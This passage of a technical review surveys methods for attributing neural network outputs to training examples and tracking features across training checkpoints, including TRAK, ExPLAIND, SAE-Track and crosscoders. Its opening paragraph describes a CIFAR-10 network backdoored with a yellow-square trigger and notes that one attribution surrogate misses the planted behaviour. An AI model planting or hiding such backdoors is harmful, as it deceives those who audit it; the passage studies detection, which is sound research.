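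Agreement was worse for a network with a planted fault. Engel and colleagues added a yellow square to a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed their labels to a single target class, which trained the network to predict that class whenever an image contained the square. The normalised tangent kernel reached a tau of 0.643 on clean test images and 0.569 on images with the square. The last-layer kernel reached only 0.552 and 0.454, and its accuracy on images with the square was 81 points below the network's. The last-layer surrogate apparently failed to reproduce most of the planted behaviour, so someone using it to check successive checkpoints for such behaviour could easily have overlooked it.

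The surrogates also differ in how many training examples receive much of the credit. DualView is designed to concentrate credit on a few examples. With the normalised tangent kernel, Engel and colleagues never saw a small group dominate, and they warn that showing only the top examples can mislead. They believe the normalisation spreads the scores out, since the scores were more concentrated without it. The number of examples in an explanation therefore depends partly on the choice of surrogate, and is weak evidence about the network.

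### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, use the same gradients to estimate what would happen if an example were missing. They approximate the network near its final weights θ* by a straight line:

f(z, θ) ≈ f(z, θ*) + ∇f(z, θ*) · (θ − θ*)

For a classifier, f is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. With this approximation, training the network becomes logistic regression with the gradients as its inputs, and statisticians have long had a formula for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression. A simplified version of it gives

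score of example i = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

where φᵢ is the gradient for example i after random projection, φ(q) is the same for the query, and Φ stacks the φᵢ as rows. The factor 1 − pᵢ gives little credit to examples that the network already classifies with confidence. The inverse matrix plays the same role as the inverse Hessian in an influence function, and the formula amounts to an influence function with a Gauss–Newton approximation. Without the inverse, accuracy on one benchmark dropped from 0.499 to 0.056.

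TRAK takes the probabilities from the network itself, so it doesn't fit any example weights. It fixes the gradients and probabilities at one set of network weights, so each new checkpoint requires another pass over the training data and a new inverse matrix.

The accuracy figures come from a test that Park and colleagues call the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained five networks on each. For every query, they predicted the output for each half by adding up the scores of its examples. They then computed the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs, which they averaged over the five networks. TRAK scored between 0.19 and 0.42 on four tasks, and TracIn between 0.01 and 0.08.

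These results average TRAK over 5 to 100 networks, each trained on a different part of the data. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the LDS with 100 networks was 0.516, or 0.198 with the last-layer kernel. With one network, the LDS was 0.096. Averaging is reasonable for studying a training procedure, but someone following a single run has only one network. The test is also somewhat unfair to single-network scores, since it compares them with an average over several retrained networks.

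Park and colleagues also tried gradients from earlier in training. With 100 networks stopped after one epoch, the LDS on CIFAR-10 was 0.100. It rose to 0.204 after five epochs and 0.308 after 25, which shows that the gradients kept changing in ways that affected the LDS. The aim was to explain fully trained networks with less computation, so the early attribution scores may still have been right about the early networks. Park and colleagues suggest that a network's features evolve quickly at first and then stay roughly constant, and that TRAK models only the second stage.

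Averaging over 100 checkpoints from five runs worked almost as well as averaging over 100 separate networks, with an LDS of 0.329 against 0.355. This saves computation, but the average does not correspond to any single point in training.

### A sum that follows the whole path

All the surrogates so far use the gradients at one set of weights. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, instead derives a sum over examples from the training process itself. If the learning rate is extremely small, the weights move along a smooth path, and their velocity is minus the sum of the loss gradients. By the chain rule, the output on a query x then changes at the rate

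dy(x)/dt = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ)

where ℓ′ᵢ is again the slope of example i's loss with respect to the model's output on it. The dot product is the tangent kernel at that moment, Kₜ. Adding up the changes over the whole run gives

final y(x) = initial y(x) − Σᵢ ∫ ℓ′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

This formula has one term per training example and requires no fitting. To write it as a kernel machine, Domingos defines the path kernel as the integral of Kₜ over training, and the example weight aᵢ as minus the average of ℓ′ᵢ over training, weighted by the similarity Kₜ. Because Kₜ depends on the query, aᵢ does too, as Domingos acknowledges, whereas an ordinary kernel machine uses the same example weights for every query. The contributions to any one query are still meaningful.

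Real training takes steps of finite size. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, make the sum exact by treating each step as a straight line between two sets of weights. The training gradients keep their values from the start of the step, because those values determined the move. The query's gradient changes along the line, so the formula uses its average:

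contribution of example i at step s = −η ℓ′ᵢ ∇y(xᵢ, θₛ) · (average of ∇y(x, θ) from θₛ to θₛ₊₁)

The result is one kernel machine per training step. These combine into a single kernel machine with fixed example weights if ℓ′ᵢ stays constant during training and the untrained network gives the same output for every input. Bell and colleagues meet the first condition by defining the outputs as log-probabilities, so the loss is minus the log-probability of the correct class and has a constant slope of −1. They meet the second by initializing the last layer to zero.

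In practice, one estimates the average by evaluating the query's gradient at several points along each step. For a small network on artificial data with three classes, 100 points reproduced the outputs to machine precision. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a single point per step matched the outputs poorly, and Bell and colleagues used 200 points to get an accurate match.

We can check this on the two-step run, where the output on the query is the weight itself, so its gradient is always 1. The step on target 4 contributes −0.5 × (0 − 4) = 2, and the step on target 1 contributes −0.5 × (2 − 1) = −0.5. They add up to 1.5, the final weight. Another step on target 1 would add a term of −0.25 and bring the weight to 1.25, leaving the first two terms unchanged. Not having to recompute earlier terms is the main advantage over the fitted surrogates, which need new gradients for the whole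 training set after every update.

Averaging the slope over a step matters when the quantity being explained is curved, as the query's loss is. For the first step, a single slope gave a predicted fall of 6, when the actual fall was 4. Splitting the step into ten equal parts and using the slope at the start of each gives 4.2, and using 100 parts gives 4.02.

### Adding up to the output and predicting a removal

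People often judge scores over training examples by checking either whether they add up to the model's output or whether they predict the output of a model trained without some of the data. The scores in the two-step run add up exactly, so that run is a good case for trying the second test.

| Effect on the final weight | Target 4 | Target 1 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution along the path | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
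| Change if the run had not used the example | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Subtracting target 4's contribution gives a predicted final weight of −0.5. Training without target 4 gives 0.5, because the step on target 1 then raises the weight instead of lowering it.

The effects of removal add up to 0.5 instead of 1.5. At a minimum of the training loss, TRAK's single-network scores for any query add up to zero, whatever the network predicts, because the products φᵢ(1 − pᵢ) are the loss gradients with their signs reversed, and those gradients sum to zero there. This isn't a flaw in TRAK, because it estimates the effects of changing the data.

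A fitted surrogate's scores add up to its own output by construction. The first test therefore depends on how well that output matches the network's, which Engel and colleagues measured with Kendall's tau.

### ExPLAIND

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, extend the exact path sum to AdamW, to mini-batches and to changing learning rates. AdamW's running average carries each gradient into later steps, so an example gets credit at the step that used it and, in shrinking amounts, at every step afterwards. The model's output becomes

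final output = initial output − Σₛ gₛ(x) · (Σₖ uₛ(xₖ) + rₛ)

Here gₛ(x) is the average gradient of the output during step s, uₛ(xₖ) is the part of the step's parameter change that comes from training example k, and rₛ is the part that comes from weight decay. The formula treats AdamW's division by √v as fixed, so an example's attribution leaves out its effect on v. The sum is still exact, but this omission is another reason not to expect it to predict how the output would change if an example were removed from training.

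Each dot product is a sum over the network's weights, so the method can give a separate score to every combination of training step, weight and training example. Adding up the scores for one layer or one training step shows how much that layer or step contributed to the output. The same formula works for the loss or for an activation inside the network.

Eichin and colleagues checked how often the sum gave the same classification as the trained network, with 10 and with 100 points per step.

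| Network and task | 10 points | 100 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-9, cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 100% |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 99.8% | 100% |
| Transformer, addition modulo 113 | 74.8% | 100% |

The theorem guarantees agreement once the averages are accurate enough, so the table checks the numerical method and does not show that the scores are useful. The transformer result shows that a coarse estimate can fail badly.

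To test the scores for individual weights, Eichin and colleagues ranked the MNIST network's weights by importance and set the lowest-ranked 70% to 99% to zero, leaving the output layer intact. The pruned network's accuracy was comparable to that of an established pruning method that retrains the network after each round, and its outputs stayed much closer to the original network's. Retraining moves a network away from its original outputs, so the difference in outputs partly reflects the choice of comparison. The comparable accuracy is better evidence that the scores find weights the network needs.

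### Memorising and then generalising in modular addition

The addition task was to compute (a + b) mod 113, the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. The one-layer transformer trained on 4,000 sums. By about step 800 it had learned nearly all of them but still failed on new ones. Its accuracy on new sums reached 100% at step 1,939. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Nanda and colleagues had described three stages of grokking in 2023: the network memorises, then forms a general mechanism, then removes what it memorised.

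ExPLAIND attributed the most influence during memorisation to the decoder, the layer that turns internal activations into an answer. The influence of the attention and linear layers in the middle peaked next, and then the decoder's influence peaked again. The influence of the input embeddings began to rise while the general mechanism was forming and kept rising slowly to the end. The total influences of the training data and of weight decay both peaked around step 1,700, and weight decay dominated the final phase. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the middle layers first learned a general representation of the numbers, and the outer layers then adjusted to it.

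They tested this by moving layers between networks. When they copied the attention layer and first linear layer from the fully trained network into a new, otherwise random one, the new network generalised within 200 steps and skipped memorisation. Copying only the attention layer had a similar effect. Middle layers taken from step 1,539 also led to fast generalisation, with slightly lower final accuracy. Putting the fully trained network's embeddings, second linear layer and decoder into intermediate checkpoints raised accuracy by over 15%, while other combinations of layers lowered it.

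The transplant experiments are stronger evidence than the influence curves because they measure the effect of changing the network. They support the claim that the middle layers hold a reusable solution and that the outer layers adapted to it. They are less informative about timing, since only a few used layers from before the end of training.

The scores for individual training examples also changed. In the decoder, influence became periodic in the sum a + b. At first, the training sums that most affected a query were those whose answers differed from its own by a multiple of 2, and the period then grew longer. Near the end of training, Eichin and colleagues found that the similarity between two queries' influence scores roughly followed a wave with a period of 113, as expected from a network that treats numbers 113 apart as equivalent.

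### EuroLLM at 37 checkpoints

EuroLLM-1.7B is a multilingual language model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens. Eichin and colleagues had 37 checkpoints from the first phase of its pretraining, but not the weights in between. They drew one batch of 3,072 sequences in 35 languages, mixed in the same proportions as the original batches. At each checkpoint, they simulated one update on this batch and split the resulting change in loss on unseen text among the model's layers.

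The average change was −0.000605, and the scores reproduced it with an average error of about 0.00000004. In the early checkpoints, most of the improvement came through the MLP layers (which process each token separately), especially those near the output. From about step 60,000, the attention layers, which move information between tokens, contributed more, as did layers in the middle and nearer the input. Eichin and colleagues suggest that the model first built representations and then learned to make better use of context. They did not test this hypothesis with transplants like those in the smaller network.

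The accuracy figure covers only the simulated steps. Together, the 37 updates lower the loss by about 0.02, a tiny part of what the model learned, so the scores don't add up to its final output. The scores describe how the model would respond to one more batch at each checkpoint, which makes the study closer to recomputing an attribution at successive checkpoints than to adding up contributions over a run. The study also sums the gradients over the whole batch, so it attributes the changes to layers and not to individual training examples. AdamW's running average comes from the original training data, but a checkpoint stores only the average, which can't be split into contributions from individual examples.

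Eichin and colleagues treat the checkpoints as a sample of the training steps. In a separate MNIST experiment, they dropped the 40% of steps that changed the loss least, and the remaining steps still gave nearly the same predictions as the network. That result gives little support to keeping only 37 steps from a long pretraining run, although each simulated step validly describes its own point in training.

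### Costs and retraining forecasts

A full set of ExPLAIND scores is too large to store for all but the smallest models. A network with a million weights and ten outputs, trained for 1,000 steps on 5,000 examples, has 50 trillion scores. Someone who needs only totals can sum the gradients before taking the dot products. Summing first let the EuroLLM analysis run in about 15 minutes per checkpoint on one H100. Applying the method once to the smaller models took about 20 hours on an H200, while training and retraining them took less than five hours on part of an A100. Like the full TracIn sum, the method needs the weights from every step.

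Eichin and colleagues also used the LDS to test whether the scores predict the results of retraining. On the cats-and-dogs network, whose classifications the path sum reproduced perfectly, ExPLAIND scored 0.06 with random halves of the data, and TracIn and single-network TRAK both scored 0.05. On MNIST, they retrained on random subsets containing between 50% and 99.9% of the data. ExPLAIND did about as well as TracIn, and TRAK beat both except at 99.9%, where ExPLAIND did best. ExPLAIND took 170 seconds to compute the MNIST scores, compared with 114 for TRAK and 100 for TracIn.

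Their explanation is that the LDS concerns the average training run, while ExPLAIND describes one particular run. The two-step run suggests another reason may be that the path sum ignores how removing training examples changes later steps. MAGIC accounts for these changes and predicted the results of retraining far better, but its test differed from this one in several ways, so the comparison can't show which reason matters more.

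## Keeping one set of features across checkpoints

Scores for features inside the network are harder to compare across checkpoints than scores for training examples, because a training example is the same text at every checkpoint, while a feature has no fixed identity. Suppose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the checkpoint at step 5,000 gives feature 300 a score of 0.8, and another trained on the checkpoint at step 10,000 gives its feature 300 a score of 0.1. The two scores are comparable only if feature 300 represents the same thing in both SAEs, which is generally not the case when they are trained separately.

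### What SAE training leaves open

For an activation x, an SAE computes

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

Here eᵢ and dᵢ are the encoder and decoder directions of feature i, bᵢ and c are constants, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The training objective is the one given earlier, except that each coefficient is multiplied by the length of its decoder direction:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

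The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1.

An SAE's training objective does not depend on how its features are numbered, so swapping features 300 and 301 leaves it unchanged. The objective also leaves some freedom in how to divide the activations into features. According to *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, the extra features of a larger SAE may be new or may be finer versions of features in a smaller one. For example, one SAE might have a single feature for punctuation where another has separate features for commas and full stops.

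SAEs trained on the same activations can learn very different features if their random starting points differ. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* counts a feature as shared if another SAE has a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Between SAEs that differed only in starting point, 44% to 68% of features were shared, depending on the model. Among the 50 features whose removal hurt the model most, only 5% to 11% were shared in five models, three of them Pythia models.

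The sharing rate is low for important features because a single direction carries most of the variance in the middle layers of these models, and each SAE reconstructs it from a different combination of features. Removing that direction before training the SAEs and adding it back afterwards raised sharing among the top 50 features to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. The rate for the whole dictionary stayed in the same range.

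### Matching features after separate training

The most direct solution is to train an SAE at each checkpoint and then look for matching features. Inglis (2024) tried this on Pythia-70M in a course project, *Sparse Features Through Time*, and found matching features between checkpoints. Simpler features tended to appear earlier than more complex ones.

One common way to match features across checkpoints is to compute the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in the earlier SAE and every one in the later SAE.

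| | p | q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| b | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Matching each earlier feature to its nearest neighbour pairs both a and b with p. A one-to-one matching that maximises total similarity instead pairs a with q and b with p, for a total of 1.65, compared with 1.00 for pairing a with p and b with q. The one-to-one rule misses a merger if the network really has combined a and b into one feature, and the nearest-neighbour rule wrongly indicates a merger if it hasn't.

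*Mechanistic Permutability* matches features across SAEs by how close their encoder and decoder weights are, after adjusting for each feature's activation threshold. The matching requires no text, but the paper applies it to different layers of one model, not different checkpoints.

A missing match is hard to interpret because, at the sharing rates above, between about a third and just over half of the features would lack a match even if the network had not changed. Training a second SAE at the same checkpoint gives a baseline rate of missing matches. Matching by direction also fails if a feature keeps its meaning but changes direction. Comparing the texts on which two features are active avoids that problem, but requires running both checkpoints on the same text.

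### Starting each SAE from the previous one

SAE-Track, the method of Xu and colleagues, trains an SAE from scratch only at the first checkpoint. Each later SAE starts from the previous SAE's weights and continues training on activations from its own checkpoint.

On the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the first SAE was trained on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and the rest on 15 million each. The SAEs covered every saved checkpoint up to about step 23,000 and every fifth one after that. Training them all took roughly 1.1 billion tokens, compared with about 17 billion if each had used 300 million.

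Xu and colleagues distinguish token-level features, which respond mainly to one word such as "century", from concept-level features, which respond to related words such as "authentication" and "getRole()". They describe three phases:

- During initialisation and warm-up, token-level features are already present, and most other features look like noise.
- In the emergent phase, concept-level features begin to form. The examples of this phase come from about steps 5,000 to 11,000.
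- In the convergent phase, both kinds settle into stable meanings.

A feature can keep the same number across checkpoints while its meaning changes. One feature at first responded to the word "firm" in every sense, including "hold firm" and "oil firm", but ended up responding only to companies. Others started out responding to one word and ended up responding to a different word or to a concept.

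To measure how features form, Xu and colleagues take the 25 tokens in context that activate a feature most strongly at the end of training. They then go back through the checkpoints and compute

progress at step t = average similarity among these 25 activations − average similarity among random activations

If the 25 activations have an average similarity of 0.7 and random ones average 0.3, the progress is the difference, 0.4. Token-level features had high values from the start, while most concept-level features rose gradually. Choosing the tokens at the final checkpoint favours a high value there, so the shape of the rise is more informative than the rise itself. This version of the measure uses the network's own activations, so a tracking error at an intermediate checkpoint can't affect it.

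The decoder directions also changed a lot, and they often kept changing after a feature's meaning had stabilized. A tool that monitors the network along a fixed direction could therefore become inaccurate even though the feature's label is still correct. But some of this change may come from the SAE, which continues to train at every checkpoint. Xu and colleagues also trained in reverse order, starting from the final checkpoint, and found similar patterns, so the forward order alone doesn't explain the results. Continuing to train an SAE on activations from a single checkpoint would show how much its directions change when the network doesn't.

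### The continuity theorem

Xu and colleagues justify the method with a theorem about a single training step. It assumes that the gradient is never longer than G, and that a change in the weights changes an activation by at most L times as much. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weights by at most ηG, so the activation moves by at most ηLG. If η is smaller than ε/(LG), then

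‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖ < ε

The result is correct but covers only one step. Most of Pythia's saved checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and the later part of the SAE-Track schedule skips 5,000 steps at a time. Over N steps, the same argument gives a limit of Nε. For an activation of length 10 and ε = 0.01, one step changes the activation by at most 0.1% of its length, but the limit after 1,000 steps is 10, its full length. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so a limit on the gradient's length does not limit Adam's steps in the same way.

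In practice, activations probably move much less than the limit allows, because training steps partly cancel each other. Experiments support SAE-Track better than this limit does. Its later SAEs converged much faster than an SAE trained from scratch on the final checkpoint, and ended with similar reconstruction and sparsity. This shows that the updated SAEs still reconstruct the activations well, but not that each feature kept its identity.

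Xu and colleagues present SAE-Track as a tool for studying how features develop, not for enforcing consistent tracking. They concede that strict tracking from the start of training isn't feasible, partly because features merge and saved checkpoints are too far apart. In one small GPT-2 model, nearly all activations briefly pointed in the same direction early in training, which disrupted tracking at that point.

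### One crosscoder for all checkpoints

A crosscoder learns the features of all checkpoints together. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024 to compare layers and models, and Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted them to training checkpoints. They run the same text through every checkpoint and collect an activation aₜ for each token at each checkpoint t. The crosscoder computes

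z = σ(Σₜ Eₜ aₜ + b)

âₜ = Dₜ z + cₜ

Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix Eₜ and decoder matrix Dₜ, but there is only one list of coefficients z. The function σ sets most of them to zero. Training minimises

Σₜ ‖aₜ − âₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(zᵢ ‖dᵢ,ₜ‖)

where dᵢ,ₜ is the decoder direction of feature i at checkpoint t, and Ω is a function that penalises non-zero values.

The length of dᵢ,ₜ, called the decoder norm, indicates whether the feature is present at checkpoint t. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2 on some token and decoder norms of 0, 0.5 and 1 at three checkpoints. It adds vectors of length 0, 1 and 2 to the three reconstructions. If the network at the first checkpoint doesn't contain the feature, a norm above zero there would worsen the reconstruction and raise the penalty, so training pushes the norm towards zero. The feature keeps the same index at every checkpoint, so a plot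 of its norm over time shows it appearing, growing or fading.

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using a middle layer of each model. Some features existed at random initialisation, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and usually lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Features that detect the previous token appeared at about steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. Features that a language model rated as more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 across 100 features. They also linked individual features to performance on tasks such as subject-verb agreement.

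Most features changed direction sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. Matching features between separate SAEs by cosine similarity would miss almost all of these links. A crosscoder can keep such a feature under one index because it identifies the feature by when it is active and allows it a different direction at each checkpoint.

The memory and computation needed to train a crosscoder grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, and its training cannot begin until all the checkpoints exist. SAE-Track, by contrast, can run while the network is still training. A crosscoder's coefficients also combine information from every checkpoint, so a coefficient for an early checkpoint depends partly on activations the network produced much later.

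### Dictionaries for the unembedding matrix

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, fitted crosscoders to weights instead of activations. They studied the unembedding matrix, which has one row w for each token and turns the network's last internal activation h into logits. Each logit is h · w, so between two checkpoints it changes by

Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

An answer can therefore become more likely because the activation has changed, the unembedding has changed, or both have. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 assigns a higher probability to "is" than to "are". Applying the final checkpoint's unembedding to the same activation makes "are" more likely than "is".

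On simple agreement sentences in Pythia-6.9B, a linear classifier could tell from the activations almost perfectly by step 512 whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. He and colleagues also trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding. A higher rate closed such gaps between classifier and model output sooner and barely affected the final loss. An attribution that starts from a logit can therefore change early in training because of the unembedding alone.

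To track how the unembedding itself changes, they fitted one dictionary to every token's row at 32 checkpoints. Each token has one list of coefficients shared across checkpoints, and a feature counts as active at a checkpoint only if its coefficient times its decoder norm there exceeds a threshold. The table compares this method with ordinary SAEs on Pythia-160M.

| Method | Features | Variance explained | Active features per row | Parameters |
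| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One dictionary for 32 checkpoints | 8,192 | 0.776 | 204 | 403 million |
| One wider dictionary for 32 checkpoints | 24,576 | 0.920 | 287 | 1.21 billion |
| 32 separate SAEs | 8,192 each | 0.729–0.824 | 925–1,150 | 12.6 million each |
| SAE for the final checkpoint | 8,192 | 0.793 at that checkpoint | 1,088 | 12.6 million |

The final-checkpoint SAE failed on early checkpoints. The separate SAEs fitted their own checkpoints about as well as the shared dictionary of the same width, but they used about five times as many active features, and their feature numbers didn't correspond across checkpoints. The difference in sparsity may be partly due to the settings, since He and colleagues didn't match the methods for sparsity and trained the separate SAEs for a third as many passes through the data.

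The shared dictionary has 32 times as many parameters as a single SAE, but no more than the 32 separate SAEs combined. The wider version has about as many parameters as there are numbers in the 32 matrices it describes (50,304 × 768 × 32, or 1.24 billion), so its good fit is weak evidence that it found real structure. A test of the narrower version is stronger evidence. It reconstructed eight unseen checkpoints, by interpolating between neighbouring ones, almost as well as the checkpoints it was trained on. All eight came from step 10,000 or later, so the test doesn't cover the period when the unembedding changed most.

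Variance explained is also a poor guide to the effect on predictions. When He and colleagues replaced the final unembedding of Pythia-160M with the narrower dictionary's reconstruction, the loss rose by 3.76, mostly because the logits had the wrong scale. With their main Pythia-1B dictionary, the loss rose by only 0.23.

They dated the main reorganisation of the unembedding to about steps 512 to 1,600, and 20 of their 21 Pythia dictionaries gave the same window. The lifetimes of individual features were much less stable. The next table shows how they changed with the sparsity weight λ for the 8,192-feature dictionary on Pythia-160M. (The fits at 1.0 and 1.8 also included an extra loss term for inactive features.)

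| λ | Early features that decay | Features that persist | Features that emerge late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 46% | under 1% | 53% |
| 1.0 | 28% | 43% | 28% |
| 1.8 | 7% | 83% | 10% |

The choice of checkpoints also mattered. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features belonged to the early, decaying group when the dictionary included checkpoints from step 0, but only 0.02% did when it started at step 256. The network was the same in both cases, so claims about what fraction of features persist or disappear depend heavily on the dictionary's settings.

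### Features that a crosscoder invents or hides

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested whether a decoder norm near zero means that a model lacks a feature. They compared the base Gemma 2 2B model with its post-trained chat version. They were concerned about the L1 penalty, which penalizes each feature in proportion to its coefficient times its decoder norm.

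One failure is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty removes a feature that is present but weak. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 1 and a true strength of s at some checkpoint, and the crosscoder gives it a decoder norm of r. The loss is

(s − r)² + λr

which is smallest at r = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature that grows steadily over five checkpoints looks like this:

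| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True strength | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Decoder norm | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The feature seems to appear at the third checkpoint, although it was there from the first. In a comparison of a base model with a chat model, the same effect makes a feature that is weakly present in the base model look like a product of chat training.

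The other failure is latent decoupling. Suppose both models contain the same concept at strength 1. The crosscoder can use one feature with a norm of 1 in each model, or two features, each with a norm of 1 in one model and 0 in the other. Both options give the same reconstruction and the same L1 penalty, 1 + 1. The L1 loss therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and the crosscoder may learn two model-specific features for a concept that hasn't changed.

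Minder and colleagues detect both problems with a method called latent scaling. For a feature that seems to exist only in the chat model, they find the multiple β of its chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β z d_chat − a_base‖²

They calculate β_chat in the same way and take the ratio β_base/β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally. To tell the two failures apart, they repeat the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction error, which contains the shrunken features, and on its reconstruction, which contains the decoupled ones.

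They also replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch and sets the rest to zero. Small decoder norms are then not penalized, which reduces shrinkage. Splitting a concept into two features uses two of the limited places instead of one, which discourages decoupling.

Most of the 3,176 features classified as chat-only in the crosscoder trained with the L1 penalty failed the latent-scaling test, whereas most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. Minder and colleagues then added groups of features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Near the start of a response, adding the half of the BatchTopK features with the largest norm differences closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 6% for the other half. With the L1 penalty, ranking features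 by norm difference did not identify the more useful half, but ranking them by latent scaling did.

These results bear directly on work with checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses an L1 penalty on coefficients weighted by decoder norm, so the dates at which its features appear could be too late. He and colleagues use a penalty from Ge and colleagues that levels off for large contributions:

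Σᵢ qᵢ (1 + qᵢ/α)

where qᵢ is the average of tanh(zᵢ‖dᵢ,ₜ‖) over all tokens and checkpoints, counting inactive features as zero. This avoids shrinking strong features. For small values, however, tanh is almost a straight line, so the penalty on weak features is close to L1, and a feature that is just emerging could still disappear.

Under this formula, splitting a feature in time also slightly lowers the penalty. With α = 0.01, the penalty is 0.02 for a feature with q = 0.01, and 0.015 in total for two features that each cover half of its activity. But in the sweep by He and colleagues, heavier penalties produced more persistent features, so other effects seem to outweigh this one.

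Latent scaling could be used to check whether a feature is present at each checkpoint, but it assumes that the feature has a similar direction in both versions of the network. For features whose direction changes sharply around step 1,000, the later direction would fit the early activations poorly, and the ratio could be near zero even if the feature was present.

Over full responses, the BatchTopK crosscoder's reconstruction error still accounted for at least as much of the difference between the two Gemma models as its features did. Minder and colleagues also could not distinguish a new feature from an old one that had begun to respond to different inputs. In a comparison of checkpoints, an existing feature that the network starts using at different times could therefore be mistaken for a new one.

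## Which features and circuits drive an output at each stage of training

A decoder norm indicates how strongly a feature is present at a checkpoint, but not whether the network uses it for a particular output. Determining that requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the output, or estimating the effect from gradients.

### Removing a feature and estimating its removal

Ablation sets a feature's coefficient to zero, runs the rest of the network and measures the change in a metric m, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. But a network needs many features to write a grammatical sentence, and ablating any of them can make the output worse. Activation patching therefore replaces the coefficient with its value on a second, "corrupted" prompt that calls for a different answer. For "The keys on the cabinet", which should continue with "are", the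 corrupted prompt could be "The key on the cabinet". A feature that responds equally to both prompts scores zero, which makes features that detect the plural easier to identify.

Each patch requires its own run of the network. *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of connections between components in GPT-2 Small at around 10,000, so testing them all at 32 checkpoints would take some 320,000 runs per prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from gradients:

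score of feature i = (zᵢ − z̃ᵢ) · ∂m/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the coefficient on the original prompt and z̃ᵢ is the coefficient on the corrupted one. Like other slope estimates, this estimate fails when the slope changes between the two values. Integrated gradients reduces the error by averaging the slope over several points between z̃ᵢ and zᵢ. For example, the earlier function that equals x up to 1 and then stays flat had a score of zero at x = 3. With ten points starting at 0, four have a slope of 1, so the score is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. With 100 points it is 1.02, close to the true effect of 1. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead proposes a second-order correction that accounts for the curvature.

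In a crosscoder, the slope for feature i at checkpoint t is the dot product of its decoder direction with the gradient of m. Suppose m is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", and a feature for plural nouns has a coefficient of 2 and a decoder norm of 1 at each of three checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Decoder norm | Change in m per unit of the feature | Effect on m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
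| Middle | 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Late | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A plot of the norm would be flat, but the feature's effect changes because the later layers first learn to use the feature and then come to rely on another one. A change in the unembedding alone could also change the effect, as He and colleagues found when they swapped unembeddings between checkpoints.

### Features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-160M

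Ge and colleagues measured both presence and effect with their crosscoders. To check that the decoder norm reflects presence, they trained linear classifiers to tell from each checkpoint's activations whether a feature was active. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of −0.867 with the norm, so features with larger norms were generally easier to detect.

Their 32 checkpoints include all 20 that Pythia offers before step 10,000 and only 12 from the rest of training. They find that most features last for more than 60% of these checkpoints, counting a feature as present if its norm exceeds 0.3. A feature that forms at step 1,000 and never disappears is present at 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%, so a lifetime above 60% can mean that a feature lasts for nearly all the training after it forms.

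Feature directions turned sharply near step 1,000 and then rotated more slowly, and the final directions still resembled those just after the turn. Ge and colleagues suggest that the network first learns the frequencies of single words and word pairs, and forms most of its features once it has little more to gain from those frequencies. The same two phases appeared in two Pythia-160M models with other random seeds and in a GPT-2 model. They also appeared with a different text corpus and with only 16 checkpoints. Complex features tend to peak later, but this pattern is much weaker, since complexity accounts for less than 10% of the variation in peak times.

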